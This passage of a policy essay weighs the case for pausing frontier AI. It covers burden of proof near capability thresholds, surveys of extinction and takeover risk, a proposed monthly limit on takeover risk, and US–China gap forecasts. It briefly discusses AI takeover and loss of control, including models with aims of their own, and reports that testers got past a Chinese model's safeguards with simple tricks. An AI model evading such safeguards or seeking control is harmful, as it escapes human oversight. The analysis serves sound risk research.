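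- Apply cheap, reversible safeguards while the doubt lasts. A 14% chance of a dangerous ability easily justifies a filter, while a long halt also requires a view of what the halt would cost and achieve.
- Set a deadline for resolving the doubt, and decide in advance what happens if it passes. Anthropic took almost four months to go from the July models to its November decision. At METR's current estimate, AI time horizons roughly double in that time.

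Near a threshold, the developer should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence, controls what outsiders can see and earns money if work continues. METR's review of the February report illustrates the difference this makes. The model was very probably safe, but Anthropic's argument did not show it. If Anthropic had borne that burden, it would have had to make a better case before continuing.

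No developer can prove beyond all doubt that a model lacks an ability, so requiring such proof would amount to a permanent ban. A company that stopped at every alarm would also stop harmless models, one for every two dangerous ones with the better test in the worked example. The developer should therefore have to bring the chance of danger below a stated level, and that level should be lower for steps that are harder to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights. For models far below any threshold, people who want a halt should have to make the case for it.

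The burden of proof should also apply to evidence that a company withholds. Anthropic can reasonably keep research secrets from its rivals, but it shouldn't get credit for evidence that no independent reviewer has seen.

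## Estimating the risk of carrying on

Tests help establish what one model can do, but the argument for slowing the whole field depends on a much broader estimate, the chance that carrying on ends in catastrophe, which people in AI call "p(doom)". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger also said that the risk from present models is low, according to Common Dreams. The estimate is therefore mostly about models that nobody has built yet.

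### What a figure refers to

To compare two estimates of the risk, readers need to know which outcome each one covers, by what date, and what each forecaster expects people to do in the meantime.

Estimates of AI risk can differ fourfold depending on which outcome they measure. In 2023 Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only an 11% chance that an AI takeover would kill most people in that time. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the 46% alongside Yoshua Bengio's 20% and the researcher Dan Hendrycks's figure of over 80%, with a warning that people define doom differently and often give no deadline. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that by September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an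 irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

It is easy to lose track of the period a risk estimate covers. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's ten-year figure correctly, but a few lines later presents it as the chance of destruction by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over a decade would mean only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

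People who estimate the risk from AI leave out their assumption about policy more often than any other. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, then added, "It depends on what we do next" (EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*). Amodei has given a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong", and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites that figure in arguing for a treaty. In November Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small". The two statements are consistent if he doubts that people will make those choices.

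### What AI researchers think

In the best-known survey, AI Impacts polled 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

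Another group of respondents, asked only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording or chance probably explains why their median was higher. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presented the criticism that such framing inflates the results. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that every version produced a median of at least 5%. That is good evidence that the concern doesn't come from one badly worded question, but it doesn't show that 5% is accurate, because researchers who build AI have no special record of predicting its effects on society.

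The choice of respondents matters even more. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a nearly identical question. At a February 2026 meeting for leaders in existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100, and half of them answered between 14% and 50%. Few people who think the risk is negligible would attend either event.

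For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers and included an open question about what worried them most. They did not ask for probabilities because they think such questions hide uncertainty and differences of opinion. Existential threats were not the main answer to the open question (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). This is compatible with the 5% median, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about harms that are already happening. Researchers may also want a slower pace for reasons other than extinction risk. In another recent survey, more than half of respondents favored slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

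### What forecasters think, and why many give low numbers

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on politics and economics. Hadshar describes a four-stage tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2.13% among the superforecasters and 12% among the AI experts.

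Forecasters with low estimates of extinction argued that killing everyone would be difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort. This is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, but it is not a reason to lower the estimate for a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless.

Some people on the institute's newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public give a second reason for low estimates. They expect smaller disasters to lead to protective rules long before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That is plausible, since the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to slow down within weeks. But these estimates assume that people will respond to warnings, so they can't be used to argue that no response is needed.

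Optimists also expect slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed sharply about the risk spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the skeptics put it at 0.12%, and neither group moved far toward the other. But they put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including collapses in population or well-being, at 40% and 30% respectively, so much of their disagreement was about timing.

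So far, the skeptics have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will improve. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems achieved this in July 2025. One question is weak evidence about catastrophes, but it is a reason to raise risk estimates that are low mainly because the forecasters expected AI to improve slowly.

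The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* has the newest results, from a survey that closed on June 10, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. Panelists gave separate forecasts for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

| Who | Outcome caused by AI | By when | Estimate |
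|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.01% / 0.73% / 2.13% |
| Experts on AI, 2022 | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.35% / 5% / 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
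| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Same | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
| AI forecasting systems, 2026 | About a billion deaths | 2030 / 2050 | Under 0.5% / under 5% |
| Hubinger | All humans die | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Turner | All humans die | Ten years | One in three |

*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, the project that produced the AI forecasts. Even if extinction is much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity, Hubinger and Turner give far higher estimates than any panel in the table. They may know more than the panels about what companies are building, but people who join a safety team were probably more worried to begin with.

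### Turning a total into a monthly limit

The AI Futures Project has proposed that the government directly limit the risk that a company causes an irreversible AI takeover. Several independent assessors with access to the company's systems would estimate that risk, and the company would have to keep the weighted average of their estimates below a monthly limit.

The group illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover along the way. Suppose that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group calculates, each could incur roughly 1% a month. If the risks are independent, the total is

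R = 1 − (1 − r)^(n × m)

where r is each company's monthly risk, n is the number of companies and m is the number of months. At 1% a month, three companies reach 40% after about 17 months, so the arithmetic is right. A 75% risk over 18 months corresponds to about 2.5% a month each, so the companies would have to cut their monthly risk by about 60%.

But 17 months is slightly less than the full-speed period, and regulation is meant to lengthen that period. If the companies took an extra 12 months, roughly what the group thinks America's lead allows, a 1% monthly limit would permit a total risk of 60% over the 30 months. Keeping the total at 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%. A fixed monthly limit therefore suits a slowdown poorly, because it allows more total risk the longer companies take. A limit on the total risk of reaching a given capability level would avoid this.

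The group compares its figure to American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure condition at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour. One percent a month is about one in 73,000 per hour, nearly 14,000 times as high, for an outcome that could be far worse than any plane crash. Aircraft engineers can calculate such small probabilities because they have measured how often the parts fail. A risk assessor at an AI company would have no comparable data, and the group acknowledges that getting even to 1% might be extremely difficult.

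How assessors combine their estimates could also decide the result. If three of them estimate 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the company barely complies on the median of 1% but fails badly on the average of 3.7%. Assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover becomes irreversible. The AI Futures Project suggests using early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data center, because governments might have lost the power to intervene long before a billion people had died.

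### What a delay would buy

Someone deciding whether to slow down needs to know the difference that slowing down would make:

risk reduced = risk if development carries on − risk if it slows

A pessimist might think that catastrophe is 90% likely and that a year's delay would lower the risk to 89.9%. An optimist might think the same delay would lower the risk from 2% to 1%. The optimist then has ten times as much reason to want the delay. Slowing down can also raise the risk if it lets a more careless developer take the lead.

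Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, doesn't know how likely extinction is, but he joined the scientific advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety anyway. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he reasons that if such work reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whatever the total risk. This method calls for caution, because almost any project looks worthwhile if its supporters can claim a reduction of that size without evidence.

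Estimates of the reduction vary widely. The AI Futures Project's illustration implies 35 percentage points, though its numbers are only an example. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the most political will and 75% with almost no effort to prevent it. These are one person's judgments, and the plans differ in much besides speed, including how many people and computers work on safety, so the estimates can't isolate the value of time.

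The 2026 expert panel comes closest to measuring how the pace of progress affects risk. Its median risk estimates for 2100 are 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, a difference of eight percentage points. Even panelists who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that faster progress leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. But the panel was comparing two scenarios, and a policy to slow AI might not produce the slower one. AI might progress slowly because the research turns out to be hard everywhere. If it slows because American companies hold back, rivals can catch up and unused methods can accumulate. A delay of a few months also achieves much less than keeping AI at the level of an assistant until 2030. Eight points is therefore a generous guess at how much the panel would expect any policy now under discussion to reduce the risk.

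A better study would ask forecasters about a particular measure, as the Forecasting Research Institute has done for biology. In its *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. The experts expected safeguards on models, combined with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to bring it back to about 0.4%. Most of them didn't expect AI to pass that test before 2030, but a model had already done so by the time the study appeared. They could still be right about the safeguards. A similar study could compare a 14-day waiting period with a 90-day one.

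### Whether these numbers change decisions

No frontier developer is known to have stopped because an estimate of catastrophic risk passed a set threshold. OpenAI partially paused in response to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a senior Treasury official as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A different risk estimate would not answer that objection.

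Many officials already give risk estimates that seem to justify more caution than current policy reflects. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 40% of national security professionals gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people or more by 2050, and 61% put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing American leadership in AI. The sample was only 111 people, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the survey. But if the answers are even roughly representative, getting officials to accept a risk estimate is not enough to change government policy.

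Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, said in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, denied that there had been any such odds and said physics had ruled the danger out. AI researchers have no comparable theory that could settle whether further scaling is safe. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that there aren't even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of AI that builds its own successors.

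The best argument against using numerical risk estimates at all is Shendruk's objection that a figure like 10% sounds scientific when no data support it. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford agrees, and adds that people often make predictions to get attention and that even an accurate one may not help. For example, a mainframe computer maker carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power without considering that people might get it from laptops and game consoles.

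Even careful surveys can be misreported. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists what share of the panel would eventually judge that a given AI scenario had come true, then reported the answers as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the error after a reader pointed it out (see the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*).

Refusing to give numbers also has drawbacks, because a company that calls its risk "low" may mean one in a million or one in 20. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers even a 10% chance of extinction "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). With numbers, people can see such disagreements, though they can't resolve them that way. Risk estimates are too unreliable to trigger a halt automatically, and a company that had to stay below a monthly limit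 would press its assessors for a low figure. The estimates are more useful for comparing two policies, because some of the errors in the two totals may cancel out.

Forecasts of smaller harms can at least be checked. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the general public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters think that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will come by 2035. Harford suggests that harms of this size might reveal something about the larger risks, though an AI that waited to act against people until it could win would cause few small disasters first.

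## Forecasting what rivals will do

The Treasury official's claim that America can't pause because China won't is a forecast, and so is the reply that the United States has months to spare. Several companies' safety policies also depend on what the company believes about its competitors. A useful forecast covers how far behind a rival is, how fast it would catch up if the leader stopped, whether it would stop too, and how careful it would be if it took the lead. The size of the gap isn't enough to predict what a rival will do, since one that is far behind might steal the leader's model and one that is close might welcome an excuse to stop.

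### How far behind the followers are

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, though Lifland estimates that it sets the company back by only a few days of progress.

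Government tests suggest that the American companies are close to each other. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), includes scores for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GPT-5.5 scored 41%. On a set of hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead, 71% to 66%.

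Far more people have tried to measure the gap with China. Every frontier model since 2023 has been American according to Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Chinese models have trailed by between four and 14 months, with an average of seven.

CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together, using the formula

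p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. It then looks up when American models first had the ability that a Chinese model has now. In April, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released some eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

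On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI's figure is more reliable because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results and kept some of them private, so developers would find it hard to train on the answers. V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics contest, close to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a private programming test it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

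Percentage gaps between US and Chinese models can mislead. Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in the spring, according to Caixin Global (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. Averages like these can shrink simply because both countries' models are close to full marks on the easier tests. They also don't measure how many months a government has before a rival catches up.

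Even a gap in months depends on how people define it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that companies release models in jumps, so a rival's score usually falls between two of the leader's. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 today, and the leader released a model scoring 148 ten months ago and one scoring 152 six months ago. The gap is ten months measured from the weaker model, six from the stronger one and eight from a line drawn between them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) had trailed closed ones by an average of four months and eight index points since January. But it also found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points is almost seven months, not four.

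| Who made the estimate | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months; about 2 on DeepSeek's chosen tests |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, about 4 in hacking |
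| AI Futures Project | The United States and China, August 2026 | 4 to 8 months |
| Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym | American companies and Chinese models, November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The tests in the table compare models that the public or the government can use, while a pause would mostly affect models that exist only inside companies. If an American developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it and a Chinese developer waits only one month, the true gap is three months longer than the gap between their release dates. Outsiders know little about how long Chinese companies wait before releasing their models.

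### How long China would need to catch up

For a pause, the lead that matters is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability. Most of the measures above look backward instead, to when the leader was as capable as the rival is now. The two are equal only if the rival moves as fast as the leader did. More generally,

T = G / v

where T is the time needed to catch up, G is today's gap in months, and v is the rival's speed as a fraction of the leader's past speed.

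The AI Futures Project estimates that G is 4 to 8 months and that T would be about a year if the United States halted. It doesn't show a calculation, but these figures imply that China would move at one-third to two-thirds of the American pace. The group's reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and after a halt there would be no new American models or algorithms to copy.

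Amodei said that American companies' lead rarely exceeds 6 to 12 months, whereas the AI Futures Project estimated the present gap, so his higher figure does not necessarily imply a larger lead. Both are compatible with Epoch AI's average of seven months. The bigger uncertainty is v, China's speed. With a six-month gap, China would catch up in a year at half speed and in six months at full speed. If it stole the leading model's weights, it would catch up as soon as it got them running.

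A single figure hides this spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that China steals the leading model within a month, a 30% chance that it continues at its present speed and a 50% chance that it slows by half. If China is six months behind, it would take about eight months on average to catch up. But there is a 50% chance that it would need six months or less, so a government that counted on a full year would have an even chance of being wrong by at least six months.

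The one-year estimate also assumes that all American frontier developers stop. If Anthropic stopped alone, OpenAI and Google could pass it within months, and Chinese developers could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's newest models.

### What followers get from the leader

Distillation is the easiest way to learn from a stronger model. A follower sends the model many questions and tasks, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. This saves much of the expensive trial and error that the stronger model's training required. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to collect answers from American models.

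Followers also learn from published research and people who change jobs. Even the news that a method works can save them months of trying others. Theft gives them the most, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. It argues that racing ahead could let China steal a much better model, and that slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead. This is a good argument for securing the weights before training the next model.

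A pause slows followers only if it cuts off what they are copying. If the leader stops training but keeps selling its best model, rivals can still distill that model and may close most of the gap at their usual speed. They would slow down only as they ran out of things to learn from it.

Recent events are a rough test of how much followers depend on distillation. By November, American companies had made distillation harder, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. We would expect this if followers depended heavily on distillation, but Ahmed also blamed export controls and the state of China's own chip technology, so it is unclear how much of the change came from distillation.

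There is also evidence that Chinese developers can advance without copying the best American model. In April, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview because it was so good at building cyberattacks. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's newest open-weight model had similarly strong abilities. Z.ai is very unlikely to have distilled Mythos Preview, since it couldn't use it. But it could have learned from other American models, such as GPT-5.5, which did slightly better than Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles.

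Ideas also flow out of China. In 2024 DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs less compute, and researchers around the world adopted it. Because Chinese companies publish the weights of so many models, each company can build on the others' best work, and those models would remain available during an American halt. The House report attributes "much" of China's apparent progress to American models, but nobody has published a credible estimate of how much. It would be reckless to assume that China merely copies and would stall without American help.

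### China's shortage of chips

China has plenty of electricity but not enough advanced chips. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

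A training run that took all of Colossus 2 three months would take Horinger about three and a half years. If, for illustration, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, it would be about 2.4 years before Horinger could train what Colossus 2 can train today. Chinese models are only months behind, so their developers must be making up the difference. They may use several sites, rent chips abroad, work more efficiently or learn from American models. American companies also don't devote a site like Colossus 2 to every model.

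DeepSeek has begun to reduce its dependence on American chips. In December it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so the shift matters mostly because it frees DeepSeek's other chips for training and research.

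The shortage should hurt China more as AI takes over research. Under a formula Tadepalli borrowed from Greenblatt, a country with equally good researchers but a tenth of the computing power for research would improve its software at about 35% of the leader's speed. If AI did all the research on those same chips, the figure would drop to 10%. A country six months behind in software would need 17 months to reach the leader's current level in the first case and five years in the second. These figures ignore copying and theft, which would become more tempting.

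### Would a rival stop, and how careful would it be?

Chinese leaders have some of the same reasons to slow down as American leaders, since losing control of AI would threaten them too. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both governments had expressed concern about the technology. Amodei praised the White House for steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The AI Futures Project thinks China might voluntarily follow an American slowdown. None of this commits China to slowing down, and it has a strong economic reason to continue. According to the House report, the State Council, China's cabinet, has ordered the creation of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

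Forecasts about American rivals have better evidence, because OpenAI has already slowed down once. But it did so after an embarrassing accident, so this is weak evidence about whether it would stop because Anthropic had.

The evidence on Chinese companies' caution is mixed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI had it build attacks step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did. Z.ai then delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, citing safety. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to do this, according to *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Yet Fasano and colleagues got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple tricks.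 They work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the design of the safeguards matters little once the weights are public, because anyone can remove them for a few thousand dollars.

These tests measure protection against misuse by customers. They provide almost no evidence of how well Z.ai or DeepSeek would control a model that had aims of its own, and the Hugging Face attack showed that American companies have hardly proved they can do so either. A company may also behave differently as the leader than it did as a follower. Publishing weights is a good way to win users from stronger competitors, so a company with the best model would have less reason to do it. The House report notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

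### How past forecasts went wrong

In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. By Epoch AI's measure, the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. Schmidt later admitted he had been surprised by how quickly China caught up.

Forecasters made the opposite mistake in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat American models at some web programming and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a popular ranking of text models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

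The popular rankings had measured real strengths, but not the ones that matter most for national security. A week after the release, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 attack-building tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

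Any reassurance from those results was also soon out of date, because GLM-5.3 came out within about two months. The House report concluded that China could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But its main example, GLM-5.3, matched a model that Anthropic had announced five months earlier, and CAISI had already put the hacking gap at about four months in June. The gap had barely changed, but the abilities that Chinese models were catching up to had become much more dangerous.

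Companies that want lighter rules, legislators who want money for American AI, and Chinese developers who want customers all gain from making the gap between American and Chinese AI look small. The House report, for example, recommends that Congress help build an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. People who want a slowdown have the opposite incentive, because a large lead makes stopping look safe. The AI Futures Project is in this group, although its estimate of the current gap is below the top of Amodei's range.

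The "missile gap" of the late 1950s shows how serious the consequences of misjudging a rival can be. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave some of the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, analysts had cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. By then the Kennedy administration had already sped up its own missile programs.

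The early estimates described what the Soviet Union could build if it tried as hard as possible, and politicians treated them as a count of what it had. Forecasters make much the same mistake when they assume that China will put all its resources into a race as soon as America pauses. Satellites are less help this time because they can locate a data center but can't show how capable its models are.

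### Signs that should change a forecast

- **Private tests show a different gap.** Two Chinese releases in a row that are less than three months behind on tests they could not have trained on would be strong evidence that the lead is shrinking. A top place in a public ranking would be much weaker evidence.
- **Distillation gets harder and Chinese progress holds up.** This would suggest that China could keep going at close to full speed during an American halt. If progress slowed sharply, the one-year estimate would look more plausible.
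- **A Chinese company trains a frontier model entirely on Chinese chips.** Export controls would then buy less time than most forecasts assume.
- **Somebody steals the weights of a leading model.** The lead over the thief would be close to zero, whatever the benchmarks had shown the week before.
- **Chinese developers stop publishing their best weights.** They might be acting more cautiously or hiding an advance. Either way, outsiders should widen their range of estimates.
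- **Beijing delays a model at some cost to itself.** A costly delay would be much better evidence that China might stop than another speech about safety.
- **An American company's internal models pull away from its public ones.** The true lead would be larger than release dates suggest, and so would the prize for stealing it.

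## Weighing the estimates: a worked decision

Someone who has estimated the risk of carrying on and forecast what rivals will do still has to combine the two. One simple rule compares the total expected harm of pausing with that of continuing. Let C be the chance of catastrophe if development continues, and P the chance if the leader pauses, keeps its lead and later resumes. During the pause a less careful rival may take over, with probability q, and the risk is then R. D is the cost of the delay itself, such as cures that arrive late, in the same units as the risks. If D is 1, the delay is as bad as one extra percentage point of risk. A pause is better if

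P(1 − q) + Rq + D < C

The three risks have to refer to the same catastrophe over the same period. C can come from surveys and expert judgment, and q from forecasts of how fast rivals would catch up.

Take some invented numbers for a one-year pause: C = 20, P = 12, R = 30 and D = 1, all in percentage points. If no rival could take over, pausing would cost 13 points and continuing 20. Every percentage point of q adds 0.18 to the cost of pausing, so the highest q at which a pause still makes sense is

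(C − P − D) / (R − P) = (20 − 12 − 1) / (30 − 12) = 39%

Changing one of the other inputs can move that limit a long way. These numbers are invented too.

| C | P | R | D | A pause is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 30 | 1 | 39% |
| 14 | 12 | 30 | 1 | 6% |
| 20 | 12 | 30 | 5 | 17% |

Two people could therefore agree on a 25% chance of a rival taking over and still disagree about pausing, because one puts C at 20 and the other at 14.

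### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose that q is equally likely to be 20% or 70%. The average is 45%, which is above the limit, so without more information the best choice is to continue, at an expected loss of 20 points. (Pausing would cost 21.1.)

Now suppose the government can learn q before it decides. If q is 20%, it pauses and loses 16.6 points. If q is 70%, it continues and loses 20. The average loss is 18.3, so learning q is worth 1.7 points. On these numbers, intelligence about one rival is worth more than avoiding a year's delay, which would save 1 point.

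A real forecast would sometimes be wrong. If it picks the right value of q 80% of the time, the expected loss is 19.2 and the forecast is worth 0.8 points, less than half as much as a perfect forecast. If it is right less than about 62% of the time, it is worth nothing, because the government would continue whatever the forecast was. Even a perfect forecast would be worth nothing if the two possible values of q were 45% and 70%, because continuing is better in both cases.

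### The input that most often reverses the choice

If q is 30% and the other numbers from the first example stay the same, pausing loses 18.4 points, slightly less than continuing does. The table gives the value at which each input, changed on its own, would make continuing the better choice.

| Input | Value in the example | Continuing becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| C, risk of continuing | 20 | Below 18.4 |
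| P, risk after a successful pause | 12 | Above 14.3 |
| R, risk if a rival takes over | 30 | Above 35.3 |
| q, chance that a rival takes over | 30% | Above 39% |
| D, cost of delay | 1 | Above 2.6 |

A fall of 8% in C alone is enough to reverse the choice, which makes C look like the most sensitive input. But people who think AI is less dangerous usually think so in every scenario, and would lower P and R too. If all three are halved, pausing loses 9.7 points and continuing loses 10, so a pause is still better.

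The gap between C and P, which is how much a successful pause would reduce the risk, is the most important input. It has to be at least 5.7 points here. Estimates of what slower progress would achieve range from eight points, on a generous reading of the 2026 expert panel, to 35 in the AI Futures Project's illustration. A pause that delays dangerous AI by only a few days might achieve a small fraction of a point, in which case no forecast about China could make it worthwhile. The first question for someone preparing for this decision is therefore what researchers would do with the extra time, and the second is how fast rivals would move.

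### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI could prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as adding about 0.75 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If AI could prevent only a fifth of them, the equivalent increase in risk would be 0.15 points. Scientists could also keep looking for cures with existing models during a pause in frontier training.

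Delay also postpones economic growth. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction growth is worth. In his simplest model, people should run the AI for another year if

v < g / δ

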